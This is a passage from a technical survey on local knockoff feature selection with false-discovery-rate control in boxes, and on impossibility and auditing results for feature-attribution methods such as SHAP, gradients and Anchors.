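1. No row enters or leaves the box, so the rows outside it are untouched.
2. Inside the box, the joint distribution of features and copies stays the same by exchangeability.
3. The distribution of Y given the features and copies depends only on the features, because the analyst made the copies without looking at Y. The new features are still in the box and differ from the old ones only in S, so they give Y the same distribution as before.
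4. The swapped sample therefore has the same distribution as the original, and so do its scores.
5. For rows in the box, this exchange is the same as exchanging S in the entire dataset. By locality and swap equivariance, it trades the scores at z of the features in S for those of their copies.

Flipping the signs of any subset of the differences for features in J therefore leaves their joint distribution unchanged, and the filter's guarantee still applies.

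This covers everything in Theorem 3.1, because an r-local null is a local null at every point of the box and is therefore irrelevant inside it. J can also include features that are not local nulls. At (1, −2) with r = 1, it includes feature 2, which has no effect while the switch stays off. The bound of q therefore holds even if we count feature 2 as a false discovery.

In the example with ten features and a switch, all eleven are irrelevant inside a box where the switch stays off. Every feature selected there is a false selection, so control at 0.2 means the filter selects nothing in at least 80 per cent of samples. For most inputs, Gimenez and Zou's definition would leave the switch out of the count.

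The five steps require only that the features determine the distribution of Y, not that the joint density be positive. The argument therefore also applies to a fixed model, where Y is exactly f(X), without the added noise that the original proof needs. If the model's output does not change as a feature moves inside the box, that feature's sign is equally likely to be positive or negative.

Theorem 3.1 as stated can also be proved from Gimenez and Zou's own propositions by swapping one feature at a time. For an r-local null j, the rule is to exchange feature j when all the other features are within r of their values at z. The decision does not depend on xⱼ, so this is a local swap. It exchanges only local nulls, and it picks feature j throughout the box. Propositions 5.1 and 5.2 then imply that flipping the sign of Wⱼ(z) does not change the joint distribution of the differences. Flipping several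 signs in turn does not change it either. This proof avoids the faulty proposition, but it does not cover features like the switch, which matter only outside the box.

### Why the neighbourhood must be a box

Many explanation methods use a round neighbourhood, but a swap can move a row out of it. Suppose the neighbourhood has centre (0, 0) and radius 1, and a row has features (0.9, 0) and copies (0, 0.9), both at distance 0.9 from the centre. Swapping feature 2 alone gives copies (0, 0) and features (0.9, 0.9), which are at distance 1.27 and so outside the neighbourhood. The reverse swap brings a row in from outside without changing its outcome.

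This can destroy error control even for a feature that is null everywhere. Suppose two independent features are uniformly distributed between −2 and 2, the outcome is x₁², and the copies are independent draws. Each column's score is the absolute correlation between its square and the outcome, computed only on rows whose features and copies both lie in the ball of radius 1 around (0, 0). Feature 2 is unrelated to the outcome, but within the ball a row with a large x₁² must have a small x₂². The two squares therefore have a correlation of −1/3, and feature 2 scores about 0.33. Its copy scores about 0, because the ball condition applies to the copies separately and x₁ does not constrain them. With a few hundred rows, feature 2 outscores its copy almost every time. If the ball is replaced by a square box from −1 to 1, x₁ and x₂ remain independent, and feature 2 and its copy both score about 0.

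The condition on the copies is also necessary. Suppose an analyst keeps every row whose features lie in the box around (1, −2), wherever the copies fall. About 750 of the 10,000 rows would remain, instead of 56. But x₁ would range only from 0 to 2, with a standard deviation of 0.50, while its copy would still have a standard deviation of 1. If the outcome in these rows is pure noise, the regression coefficient of x₁ varies about twice as much as that of its copy. As a result, x₁ has the larger absolute coefficient in about 70 per cent of samples instead of 50, even though it is null.

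The sides of the box need not be equal. The swap argument works for any region defined by a separate set of allowed values for each feature, such as an age range combined with a list of occupations. It works for no other kind of region, because a region that stays intact under every swap must contain every mixture of the coordinates of its points. In the running example, the region where x₂ is negative and x₁ takes any value qualifies, and it keeps about 2,500 of the 10,000 rows. As Gimenez and Zou mention, their definition of a local null extends easily to general subsets of the input space, but the guarantee extends only to subsets of this form.

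### Regions that no swap can alter

Another way to keep each row in its region is to define the regions by variables that are never swapped. *Searching for local associations while controlling the false discovery rate* (Gablenz, Sesia and colleagues, 2024) divides the variables into features X, which are tested, and covariates Z, which are used only to form subgroups. In a genetic study, X would be the variants and Z might include sex and age. The subgroups can differ from feature to feature. The null hypothesis for feature j in subgroup ℓ is that, for everyone in the subgroup, the outcome is independent of feature j given the other features and the covariates.

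Only the features have copies, and the copies must be exchangeable with the features given Z. A swap does not change Z, so it cannot move a row to another subgroup, and subgroup membership does not depend on the copies. If we treat x₂ as a covariate in the running example, the subgroup with the switch off contains about 5,000 of 10,000 rows. But the method then no longer tests x₂ itself.

Gablenz and colleagues criticise the earlier approach because its neighbourhoods depend on the synthetic copies as well as the real features, which can make them harder to interpret. This is a mild problem for the hypotheses, because whether a feature is an r-local null depends on the real features and the outcome. The copies only determine which rows are available for the test, though the resulting loss of rows is a more serious problem.

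In place of r-locality, they require that swapping a feature with its copy within one subgroup exchange that subgroup's two scores and have no other effect. One way to satisfy this is to compute each subgroup's scores from its own rows. They also allow a method that uses more of the data. For each entry in the table, they toss a coin to decide whether to swap the real value with its copy, which produces a "cloaked" dataset that hides which values are real. The scores for feature j in a subgroup may use the cloaked data from all subgroups, provided that only the subgroup's own rows are used to tell feature j from its copy.

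In the running example, a regression on the uncloaked rows with the switch on gives X₁ a coefficient of 1 and its copy a coefficient of 0. After cloaking, each of the two columns holds the real feature in half of the rows, and both coefficients are 0.5. Someone analysing the switch-off subgroup learns that this pair of columns matters elsewhere and can penalise both coefficients less heavily, but can't tell which of the two to favour. Gablenz and colleagues use the information in their regressions through penalties of this kind.

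Fair-coin signs therefore do not require r-local scores. Distant rows may affect the size of the two scores, as long as their effect does not depend on which is the real feature and which is the copy. This condition is enough to control false discoveries, but it does not guarantee that an explanation depends only on nearby data. A change in one subgroup's outcomes can still alter the scores reported for another.

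Gablenz and colleagues also put the differences for all features and subgroups into one list and apply a single threshold. If the subgroups are fixed in advance, their Theorem 1 bounds the false discovery rate across the whole list at the target level. Theorem 3.1 does not provide this bound for selections pooled across boxes.

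## Selecting features at chosen locations

Theorem 3.1 describes the output of Gimenez and Zou's Algorithm 1. The analyst supplies a dataset, a target rate q, a radius r and locations z₁, …, z_L that are at least 2r apart. The algorithm then runs as follows.

1. Generate a knockoff copy of every row, using the whole dataset.
2. At location z, keep the rows whose features and copies both lie in the box B(z, r).
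3. Compute a score for each feature and each copy from these rows alone.
4. Subtract each copy's score from its feature's score, and find the threshold with the usual knockoff rule.
5. Select the features whose difference reaches the threshold.

Steps 2 to 5 run separately at each location, so every location has its own threshold and its own list.

In an example from the slides for Gimenez and Zou's conference talk, the outcome is x₂ plus noise when x₁ exceeds some value c, and x₃ plus noise otherwise. The slides list features 1 and 2 as relevant on one side of c, and features 1 and 3 on the other. Algorithm 1 can't be expected to find feature 1 at either location if neither box crosses c, because changing x₁ within such a box doesn't affect the outcome. Ideally, it would select only feature 2 at one location and only feature 3 at the other. To detect that x₁ determines which feature matters,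 the analyst needs a box that crosses c or a global run.

### Why the copies come first

Gimenez and Zou object to the simpler approach of running the ordinary knockoff procedure on only the rows whose features lie in the box. They say the copies would have to imitate the distribution of the features inside the box, and that there is generally no practical way to generate such copies. The Gaussian recipe, for instance, requires normally distributed features, but correlated normal features cut off at the sides of a box are no longer normal. Error control also depends on how well the feature distribution is fitted, and the fit is worse with a few hundred rows than with the whole dataset.

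Ordinary copies do not solve the problem. If the features are confined to the box but their copies are not, a null feature can outscore its copy in about 70 per cent of samples, as the previous section showed.

Step 1 can also use unlabelled data from outside the dataset. *Multiple testing* (2026) notes that a large supply of such data sometimes makes the feature distribution known very accurately. These rows can improve the copies, although they can't be used for scoring because they have no recorded outcome.

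For some distributions, though, copies for the box are easy to make. If the features are independent, the analyst can draw each copy from its feature's distribution cut off at the sides of the box. In the running example, this would keep all 750 or so rows with features near (1, −2), instead of 56. Copies are also easy to make for hidden Markov models, which geneticists often use for genotypes, because such a model restricted to a box is still a hidden Markov model. In these cases it is better to fit the distribution on the whole dataset and then restrict it to the box before generating the copies.

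### What the spacing is for

Two locations at least 2r apart in the sup norm differ by at least 2r in some coordinate, so their boxes can meet only at an edge. Without this spacing, a row could lie in two boxes. Swapping a feature with its copy in that row to flip a sign at one location would then also change the data at the other.

With separate boxes, the analyst can flip the signs of null features at each location independently. In their appendix, Gimenez and Zou toss a separate coin at each location for every local null that their swap exchanges throughout that location's box. They leave all other signs unchanged and show that the joint distribution of all the differences stays the same. Although Theorem 3.1 does not mention it, the analyst can therefore pool the differences from all L locations and apply a single threshold, as Gablenz and colleagues do with their subgroups. The false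 discovery rate of the combined list is then at most q.

### Finding the switches

Algorithm 1 needs locations where different features matter, and an analyst may not know any. Gimenez and Zou offer two heuristics for finding them.

Their Algorithm 2 starts from a set of candidate switch features and a set of candidate split values. For each pair, it divides the rows by whether the switch feature is above or below the split value, trains a classifier on each part, and scores every feature by the accuracy lost when its column is shuffled. The gap for that split is the largest difference, across all features, between a feature's scores in the two parts. The algorithm chooses the split with the largest gap. It can then split each part again, or stop and return two locations, one on each side of the split value and at least r away from it.

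The table gives the gaps for the running example, with squared error in place of accuracy and a perfect model in each part.

| Split on | at −1 | at 0 | at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.91 | 0 | 0.91 |
| x₂ | 1.19 | 2 | 1.19 |

The gap is largest at x₂ = 0, where the switch is. Shuffling x₁ raises the error by 2 when x₂ is above 0 and does not raise it when x₂ is below 0.

Candidate split values need to be chosen carefully because a few extreme rows can produce a large gap. Splitting x₁ at 3 gives a gap of 4.9 because the outputs where x₁ is above 3 are so large that shuffling the switch causes huge errors, but only about 13 of 10,000 rows are in that range. Searching one split at a time can also miss switches that work together. If feature 1 matters only when exactly one of x₂ and x₃ is positive, splitting either of them at 0 leaves every score the same in both parts, so the gap is 0 even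 though the split is correct.

The search is slow because it has to fit models for every candidate split. Gimenez and Zou say the computation grows quadratically with the number of candidate features, and suggest narrowing these down with a global selection. They also propose an alternative that takes less computation: train a single neural network on the features and copies, compute its gradients on a subsample of the data, and use the gradients to divide the space.

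The guarantee holds only if the choice of locations does not depend on the outcomes that Algorithm 1 later uses. Gimenez and Zou argue that it always holds, because the heuristics only supply inputs to Algorithm 1. But suppose an analyst looks at a null feature in ten separate boxes and keeps the box where it scores highest. Its score there is the highest of ten draws, while its copy's score is a single draw. If the scores are independent, the feature beats its copy with probability 10/11 instead of 1/2.

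Gablenz and colleagues observed this problem in a simulation with 20 features and a target rate of 0.1. A version of their method that used the same data to choose subgroups and to test them exceeded the target. Choosing on one half of the data and testing on the other controlled the rate but found fewer real effects. An analyst who uses either of Gimenez and Zou's heuristics should therefore set aside the rows used for the search, or take the locations from earlier research.

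### The experiments

Gimenez and Zou tested Algorithm 1 on simulated genotypes. Each of the 200 features is the number of copies of a genetic variant a person has (0, 1 or 2). The genotypes come from a hidden Markov model, which uses an unobserved chain of states to reproduce the correlation between neighbouring positions on a chromosome.

The outcome is a simulated disease status that depends on two levels of switches. The first switch determines which half of the other relevant features can matter, and a second switch in that half selects one of two sets of features. This gives four regions, each with its own set of relevant features, and the probability of disease in each region follows a logistic regression on that set. A switch is on when its value exceeds 1.5, meaning the person has two copies of the variant.

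These regions fit the definition of a box even though they restrict only one or two of the 200 features. With a radius of 1, a box centred at 1 in some feature allows all three values of that feature, a box centred at 0.5 allows only 0 and 1, and a box centred at 2.5 allows only 2. The centres 0.5 and 2.5 are exactly 2r apart. A location need not be a possible input, so 2.5 can be a centre even though no person has a genotype of 2.5.

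Gimenez and Zou ran the algorithm with one region (the whole space), two regions and four regions, using the absolute coefficients of a logistic regression as scores. They set a target false discovery rate of 0.2, used samples of 5,000 to 50,000 people, and averaged the results over 20 runs. When they judged each list by the features relevant in its own region, the false discovery rate was under control in every setting. Power, the share of relevant features that the algorithm finds, was lower in regions with few people.

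They then judged all three versions by the four small regions. The versions with one and two regions now exceeded the target, which the design of the experiment makes unavoidable. A perfect global list contains all four sets of features, but only one set matters in any given region. If the sets are equally large, three quarters of the list is false there, even without counting the switches. For a perfect list from the version with two regions, half is false. More data does not help, because these features do matter in other regions.

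The experiments confirm the theorem under favourable conditions. Gimenez and Zou knew the distribution of the features, gave the algorithm the best locations, and used a regression of the same form as the true model in each region. They did not test either heuristic for finding switches.

Gimenez and Zou also tested the method on real genotypes from the 1000 Genomes Project, a public catalogue of human genetic variation. The data covered about 2,000 people and 27 segments of chromosome 19, with an average of about 50 variants per segment after removing variants with correlations above 0.95. Here they had to estimate the hidden Markov model from the data. They report the same results but give no separate figures. This is some evidence that an estimated model can be accurate enough for genotypes, but the experiment was semi-synthetic and does not show that the method finds real causes of disease.

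### How many rows remain

Requiring both the features and their copies to be in the box is expensive. Suppose a region restricts k independent features, each to one half of its range, and the copies are independent of the originals. A row then has probability 1/2 of meeting each restriction with its feature, and 1/2 with its copy. Of n rows, about n/4ᵏ remain. For n = 10,000:

| Restricted features | Rows with features in the region | Rows with features and copies in the region |
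|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 2,500 |
| 2 | 2,500 | 625 |
| 3 | 1,250 | 156 |
| 5 | 313 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.01 |

With ten restricted features, an analyst would need a dataset of more than 500 million rows to get 500 in the region. A box that closely surrounded one person in all 200 features would almost certainly be empty. Practical regions therefore restrict only a few features, as in the genotype experiment.

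Even two restrictions can leave too few rows for an ordinary regression. In a sample of 5,000 people, about 313 rows would remain, but a regression on 200 features and their copies has 400 columns. A penalty on large coefficients makes the fit possible. For linear models with more features than rows, Barber and Candès (2016), in *A knockoff filter for high-dimensional selective inference*, propose screening the features first and making copies only of those that pass. Their guarantee then applies to the smaller model with only the features that passed.

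The amount of data lost depends on how common the region is as well as on the number of restrictions. Suppose 1 person in 200 carries a variant. Restricting the analysis to non-carriers keeps about 9,900 of 10,000 rows. Restricting it to carriers leaves only about 50 people, and an independent copy of the feature also shows the variant in an average of only 0.25 people among those 50. A study of people without a known mutation, like the one Gimenez and Zou propose for breast cancer, is therefore much more feasible than a study of people with it.

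The analyst can avoid losing rows because of the copies by making each restricted feature's copy identical to the original and generating the other copies so that the full set is still exchangeable. In the Gaussian recipe, this means setting the restricted feature's entry in D to 0. The copy is then in the region whenever the feature is, so five restrictions leave 313 rows instead of 10. However, the procedure can never select the restricted features, because their scores always equal those of their copies. This matters little if the analyst already knows that they are switches.

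### Choosing the radius

A smaller radius makes the result more specific but leaves fewer rows. The table shows this for 10,000 rows of the running example, at (1, −2), with independent copies.

| Radius | Rows in the box | Share of these with the switch on |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 56 | 0 |
| 2 | 1,764 | 0 |
| 3 | 6,760 | 41% |

The best radius here is 2, the largest at which feature 1 is still null throughout the box. At a radius of 3, feature 1 is relevant in the box, so selecting it would be correct for the box but misleading for the input at its centre. The guarantee holds at both radii, though for different null hypotheses, so the analyst cannot use it to choose between them.

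Moving the centre can also help. A box of radius 5 around (0, −5) contains almost every input with the switch off, and about 2,500 rows have both features and copies there. The input (0, −5) is extremely rare, so the result is best read as describing the region.

The radius also depends on the features' units. A radius of 1 is narrow for age in years and very wide for height in metres, so the analyst has to put the features on a common scale or use a box with sides of different lengths.

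Trying several radii and reporting the one with the most interesting list has the same effect as choosing locations based on the outcomes. However, the expected number of rows in a box depends only on the distribution of the features and copies, so the analyst can calculate it for many radii before looking at any outcome.

### The smallest possible selection

A region with plenty of rows can still yield an empty list. The added 1 in the threshold rule keeps the numerator at 1 or more, so the ratio can be at most q only if the denominator, the number of selected features, is at least 1/q. A non-empty list therefore contains at least 5 features when q is 0.2, 10 when q is 0.1 and 20 when q is 0.05. This minimum applies at each location separately, and dividing the space into regions reduces the number of relevant features in each.

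Suppose a region has many null features and m relevant features, and every relevant feature has a larger difference than any null feature. With q = 0.2 and m = 3, the list must include at least two null features to reach the minimum length. The two null features with the largest absolute differences both have positive differences in a quarter of samples. When they don't, a longer list occasionally meets the condition. The table gives the chance of selecting at least one feature.

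| Relevant features in the region | Samples with a non-empty list |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7% |
| 2 | 13% |
| 3 | 26% |
| 4 | 51% |
| 5 | 100% |

These figures do not depend on the strength of the effects, so more data would not improve them. In the example from the slides, with one detectable feature on each side of c, the list would be empty at least 93 per cent of the time. When a region has three relevant features, every non-empty list is at least 40 per cent false. The average false proportion stays below 0.2 because empty lists count as 0.

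Luo, Fithian and Lei (2022) call this the threshold phenomenon in *Improving knockoffs with conditional calibration*. They simulated 200 clinical trials, each comparing five drugs with a control group. Of the 1,000 drugs, 10 were effective. At a target of 0.2, knockoffs found far more of the effective drugs than the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, but at targets of 0.1 and below, knockoffs failed. A list at 0.1 must contain at least 10 drugs, which was the total number of effective drugs.

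Dropping the added 1 would remove the minimum, but the guarantee in *Multiple testing* is for the version that includes it. Without the 1, the rule would select something whenever the largest difference in absolute value was positive. In a region with no relevant features, this happens in half of all samples, so the false discovery rate would be at least 0.5.

Luo and colleagues instead add a fallback test for each feature that the filter did not select. They calculate how far the filter's false discovery rate falls below the target and use the difference to set the thresholds of these tests. The final selection always includes every feature the filter selected, and the false discovery rate stays within the target, but the method requires more computation. They develop it mainly for linear regression with normal noise, but also describe a version for knockoffs that rely on a known feature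 distribution.

Another remedy is to use a single threshold for all regions, which the 2r spacing allows. Suppose each of four regions has three relevant features. Separate thresholds would give an empty list in about three quarters of samples in each region. In a combined list, the 12 relevant features exceed the minimum of 5 even without null ones, so the procedure selects all 12 in every sample if they have the largest differences. The bound of 0.2 then applies to the combined list, and the proportion of false discoveries in any one region may be higher.

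## What a small neighbourhood leaves out

An r-local score cannot explain how an input differs from the rest of the population. People who want such an explanation often ask for completeness, the axiom that the scores must add up to the difference between the model's output at the input and some reference output. If the reference point is fixed and lies outside the box, completeness conflicts with locality in the model. If the reference is the population average, completeness conflicts with r-locality even if the model never changes.

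### Scores that add up to a gap

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, call a method complete if, for every model, population and input,

φ₁(x) + … + φ_d(x) = f(x) − E[f(X)],

where E[f(X)] is the average output over the population. SHAP with a population baseline satisfies this. No r-local method can, as long as the model's output varies outside the box:

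1. Fix the model f and an input z. Choose two joint laws that agree on the box but place the remaining rows differently outside it, so that their average outputs differ.
2. By r-locality, the scores at z are the same under both laws, and so is their sum.
3. By completeness, the two sums differ by the difference between the two averages. This is a contradiction.

In the running example, suppose we replace x₁ with its absolute value in every row where x₂ is positive. None of these rows lies in the box of radius 1 around (1, −2), before or after the change. The average output rises from 0 to about 0.40, so complete scores at (1, −2) must now add up to −0.40 instead of 0. A 1-local method returns the same scores as before.

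The conflict disappears if the reference is the average over the box:

φ₁(z) + … + φ_d(z) = f(z) − E[f(X) | X and X̃ lie in B(z, r)].

The right-hand side now depends only on the law inside the box. Shapley values satisfy this equation if the reference rows are those whose features and copies both lie in the box. At (1, 2) with r = 1, where the box average is 0.72, feature 1 scores 0.28 and feature 2 scores 0.

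These scores do not explain why a patient's predicted risk is higher than most people's. The output at (1, 2) exceeds the population average by 1, and the local scores account for only 0.28 of that. The other 0.72 is the difference between the box average and the population average. An analyst can report it as a separate number about the neighbourhood, without dividing it among the features.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau doubt that completeness is worth keeping. They combine it with sensitivity, the axiom that a feature which never affects the output must always score 0. Together, the two axioms determine every score for a model that uses only one feature. Taimeskhanov and Garreau also remark that naive local versions of sensitivity lead to contradictions. For instance, suppose a feature must score 0 at an input whenever it has no effect nearby. Both features of a two-feature model could then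 score 0 at (1, −2), even though completeness with the baseline (1, 2) requires their scores to sum to −1.

Completeness also conflicts with weak dependence, a condition on how scores change when the input moves but the model and data stay fixed. A method is weakly dependent on its input if its scores for a piecewise linear model depend only on the weights of the linear piece that contains the input, not on where in that piece the input lies. Srinivas and Fleuret proved in 2019, as Bilodeau and colleagues report, that no complete method can satisfy this condition. The gradient does satisfy it, and in the running example it is (1, 0) at both (1, 2) and (3, 2). Complete scores must add up to 1 at the first input and 3 at the second, so they cannot be the same at both.

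Using the box average does not remove this second conflict. With r = 1, the scores must add up to 0.28 at (1, 2) and 0.63 at (3, 2).

### What complete scores reveal about nearby behaviour

People often use scores to predict what would happen if a feature changed slightly. Bilodeau and colleagues argue that complete methods can be useless for this, framing the problem as a hypothesis test. A user sees only the scores at x and wants to know which of two behaviours, g⁽⁰⁾ or g⁽¹⁾, the output follows as feature j moves within δ of its current value while the other features stay fixed. A test is any rule that turns the scores into a probability of choosing g⁽¹⁾.

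The specificity of a test is its lowest probability of choosing g⁽⁰⁾ among models that follow g⁽⁰⁾. Its sensitivity is its lowest probability of choosing g⁽¹⁾ among models that follow g⁽¹⁾. Someone who ignores the scores and flips a coin, fair or biased, gets a specificity and a sensitivity that add up to 1. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that with a complete and linear method, no test does better:

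specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

"Linear" has a narrower meaning here than in the integral formula of Taimeskhanov and Garreau. It means that if a model is a sum of functions that each use one feature, the score of feature j must equal the score of the jth function on its own. SHAP and Integrated Gradients both meet this condition. The theorem also assumes that the baseline puts some probability outside the interval around xⱼ, and one distant training row is enough for this. Finally, the class of possible models must be rich enough to continue either behaviour outside the interval with straight pieces. Neural networks of reasonable size can do this.

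A model with one feature shows why the theorem holds. Let the baseline be uniform between −1 and 1, let the input be 0, and let δ be ½. Consider the models

f(t) = s·t if |t| ≤ ½, and f(t) = s·sign(t)/2 − β(|t| − ½) otherwise.

The number s sets the slope near the input, and β sets how steeply the output falls farther out on both sides. The terms with s cancel in the average output, and the outer parts contribute −β/8. There is only one feature, so by completeness its score is f(0) − E[f(X)] = β/8.

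With β = 8, the score is 1 whether the output rises near the input (s = 1), falls (s = −1) or stays flat (s = 0). If we keep s at 1 and change β to 0 or −8, the score becomes 0 or −1, although the model behaves the same near the input. With more features, the same construction works for a model that uses only feature j, since linearity reduces it to the one-feature case. A test based on these scores can't distinguish the rising model from the falling one, because their scores are identical. If it chooses "falling" with probability p for both, its sensitivity is at most p and its specificity at most 1 − p.

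A score of zero therefore does not show that the model ignores a feature. Bilodeau and colleagues mention a study of cancer trials whose authors took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on survival results.

The theorem concerns the worst case, and real models might not be as bad. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also study the models axⁿ − x at x = 1, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. They prove that a complete and linear score differs in sign from the slope for between 25 and 50 per cent of these models. For example, if n = 2, a = 2 and the baseline has mean 0 and mean square 0.75, the slope is 3 but the score is −0.5. Their proof requires the baseline to have mean 0, a condition they omit from the stated result. If the baseline is instead the single point 0.8 and n is 2, the signs differ for only about 2 per cent of models.

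The theorem does not apply to the gradient, because the gradient depends only on the model near the input. In the example above it equals s, so it distinguishes the rising, flat and falling models with certainty. Bilodeau and colleagues also claim that, for small enough δ, the gradient always reveals whether the output changes noticeably within δ. But in their proof, δ depends on the model. The claim can fail if δ is fixed in advance, because the models 0 and Kt² have the same gradient at 0, yet with a large K the second changes by a large amount within δ. A single small enough δ works for all the models if there is a common limit on how quickly their slopes can change.

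Making a complete score local is not enough either. If the baseline in the example contains only points within ½ of the input, β no longer affects the score. But the rising and falling models both score 0, because each model's output at the input equals its local average. Completeness constrains the sum of the scores, which can be unrelated to the slope.

Bilodeau and colleagues tested several methods on five tabular and three image datasets. For each dataset they trained ten neural networks and explained 20 test inputs, then moved one feature at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range in either direction. They asked whether the scores could predict

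- the direction: whether raising the feature gives a higher average output than lowering it;
- the sensitivity: whether the output varies unusually strongly as the feature moves.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all of these experiments. On the tabular data, three local methods sometimes did much better: the gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over random points near the input) and a version of LIME that samples around the input. On the images, every method was close to guessing.

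The direction test put SHAP at a disadvantage. In a linear model with a positive slope a, the SHAP score is a times the difference between the feature's value and its mean, so it is negative for every input below the mean. The test predicted a rise whenever the score exceeded a threshold, so it would often have been wrong even for a linear model. This may also explain why Integrated Gradients generally did worse with the mean as its baseline than with the minimum, since no value lies below the minimum. The theorem avoids this problem because it covers every way of interpreting the scores.

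Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that users who can run the model define their question and answer it directly, by evaluating the model at many nearby inputs. This works if there is a known limit on how fast the model's output can change as its inputs change, but the number of evaluations grows exponentially with the number of features that change together.

### Checking an explanation against data

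An applicant who receives an explanation from a bank may have no access to the model. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, ask whether a group of such applicants could check the explanations by pooling their data. They treat a local explanation at x as a region Rₓ and a simple classifier gₓ that is supposed to agree with the model in that region.

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) show in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* that eight popular explanation methods, including LIME and gradients, approximate the model locally and differ only in the neighbourhood and the measure of error. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg exclude Shapley methods from their analysis because it is unclear what region or classifier a set of Shapley values describes.

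Two quantities matter for the audit:

- **Local loss:** the share of the data in Rₓ on which gₓ and the model disagree.
- **Local mass:** the share of the whole population that lies in Rₓ.

The auditor receives n random inputs with the model's predictions and explanations, and uses them to estimate how often the local loss exceeds some limit γ. If a region has local mass λ, only about nλ of the inputs fall inside it. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that when the smallest local mass is λ, the number of inputs needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ. With fewer inputs, for any auditor there is a classifier and a set of explanations for which the estimate is wrong at least a third of the time. They also give a procedure that succeeds with a number of inputs proportional to 1/λ, apart from logarithmic factors.

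The constants in the lower bound are weak. With error tolerances of 0.01 and regions that each hold a millionth of the population, the proof rules out only samples of up to about 130 inputs. The bound becomes a serious obstacle when the regions are far smaller.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg show that regions can be forced to be this small by constructing data on three concentric spheres in d dimensions, with a third of the population on each. The middle sphere has radius 1. The outer sphere's radius is larger by 1/(3584d²), and the inner sphere's is smaller by a still smaller amount. The model returns −1 on the middle sphere and 1 on the other two. The explanation at a point on the outer sphere consists of a classifier with a flat boundary and a ball that contains the point. They prove that, for d of at least 5, either the local loss is at least 1/6 or the local mass is at most 3^(1−d).

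A large ball contains a wide cap of the middle sphere and a similar cap of a neighbouring sphere. Each point on the first cap has a partner with the opposite label directly above or below it. A flat boundary separates a pair only if it passes through the thin gap between the two points. Because the spheres curve, it can separate at most a third of the pairs. It misclassifies at least one point in each remaining pair, so it is wrong on at least a third of the points on the two caps. These caps hold at least half of the data in the ball, so the loss is at least 1/6.

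The proof handles small balls incorrectly. It assumes that the part of a sphere within 60 degrees of a given point is at most 3^(1−d) of the whole in d dimensions, but the inequality it cites shows that this part is at least that large. In 10 dimensions the part is about 5.9 per cent of the sphere, whereas 3^(1−d) is about 0.005 per cent. With the correct value, the argument supports a bound that is multiplied by about 0.87 for each added dimension, rather than by 1/3. The stated bound may still be true, but it needs a different proof.

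This matters most in moderate dimensions, where a region with 5.9 per cent of the population is easy to audit. In 100 dimensions, a 60-degree cap holds about 5 points in 100 million, so an auditor would need a sample of about 2 billion to get 100 points inside it.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg believe that gradient methods and LIME have similarly tiny regions on image data, but they argue this informally and do not measure any local masses. They are more optimistic about Anchors on tables with few features. Anchors explains a prediction by searching for a box that covers many cases and in which the model's output stays mostly the same.

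Auditing is much easier with query access to the model, because the auditor can create inputs inside the region instead of waiting for them to turn up in a sample. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg also conclude that auditing requires more access to the model. Nobody can check claims about real-world outcomes this way. But knockoff selection in a box already needs enough rows in that box to detect anything, so someone could repeat the analysis with a fresh sample of similar size.

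### What an explanation rules out

An accurate explanation may still add nothing to what its recipient already knew. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) makes this idea precise. Suppose we know that the model belongs to some class F, and we have seen its output at x₀. The model could then be any member of F with that output at x₀. After we receive an explanation, only those that would also have produced it remain possible.

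Günther and colleagues call the explanation informative if this second set is less complex than the first. They use Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a set of functions can fit random labels of 1 and −1 on n random points. An explanation that rules out some models is still uninformative if the remaining models can fit random labels just as well.

The table gives their main results. A counterfactual explanation is a nearby input that receives a different label. An anchor's precision is the share of cases in its box that receive the same label as the input.

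| Explanation | Class of models | Informative? |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Linear, with bounded coefficients | Yes |
| Gradient | Differentiable and within ε of a linear function | No |
| Gradient | All differentiable functions with outputs from −1 to 1 | No |
| Gradient | Bounded gradients that change at a limited rate | Yes |
| Gradient | Polynomials of any degree with outputs from −1 to 1 | No |
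| Gradient | Polynomials with bounded degree and coefficients | Yes |
| SHAP | Decision trees of unlimited depth | No |
| SHAP | Sums of one-feature trees of unlimited depth | No |
| SHAP | Decision trees of limited depth | Yes, for large enough n |
| Anchors with precision below 1 | Decision trees of unlimited depth | No |
| Anchors | Decision trees of small depth | Yes |
| Counterfactual | All differentiable functions | No |
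| Counterfactual | Functions of limited steepness | Yes |

The negative results for gradients come from changing a function only very close to x₀. We can bend any differentiable function that fits the random labels well, within a tiny neighbourhood of x₀, so that it has the required gradient there and keeps its value at all n points. Knowing the gradient therefore does not reduce the ability to fit labels. If slopes can change only at a limited rate, such sharp bends are impossible, and the gradient restricts the function's values some distance from x₀. The gradient needed the same limit in the argument of Bilodeau and colleagues.

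SHAP can be uninformative too, even though it depends on the model's behaviour across the whole population, including far from x₀. SHAP scores at x₀ depend only on the average output and on the outputs at points that share at least one coordinate with x₀. A deep enough tree can fit any sample using tiny leaves that avoid all such points, while the rest of the tree produces the required scores. The result holds even for sums of one-feature functions, for which SHAP recovers each feature's contribution exactly. These results are therefore not an argument against locality in particular.

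Under this definition, an explanation is informative if it reduces complexity at all, so an informative explanation may still be of little use. The definition also excludes some useful facts. Suppose we learn that feature 1 has no effect on the output anywhere in a certain box. A user who wants to change the prediction would learn that small changes to feature 1 are pointless. But this fact is uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function of two or more features. In a random sample from a continuous distribution, no two points have the same value of feature 2, so a function that ignores feature 1 inside the box can still fit any labels.

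Günther and colleagues also propose adding information to the explanation instead of restricting the class of models. A *locally stable* explanation comes with a radius r and a number δ, and guarantees that the explanations at any two points within r of x₀ differ by at most δ times the distance between the points. This guarantee makes a gradient informative for functions with bounded gradients, where a gradient alone is uninformative. The provider has to establish the guarantee for the whole ball of radius r around x₀, and a recipient needs data inside that ball to check it from sampled predictions.
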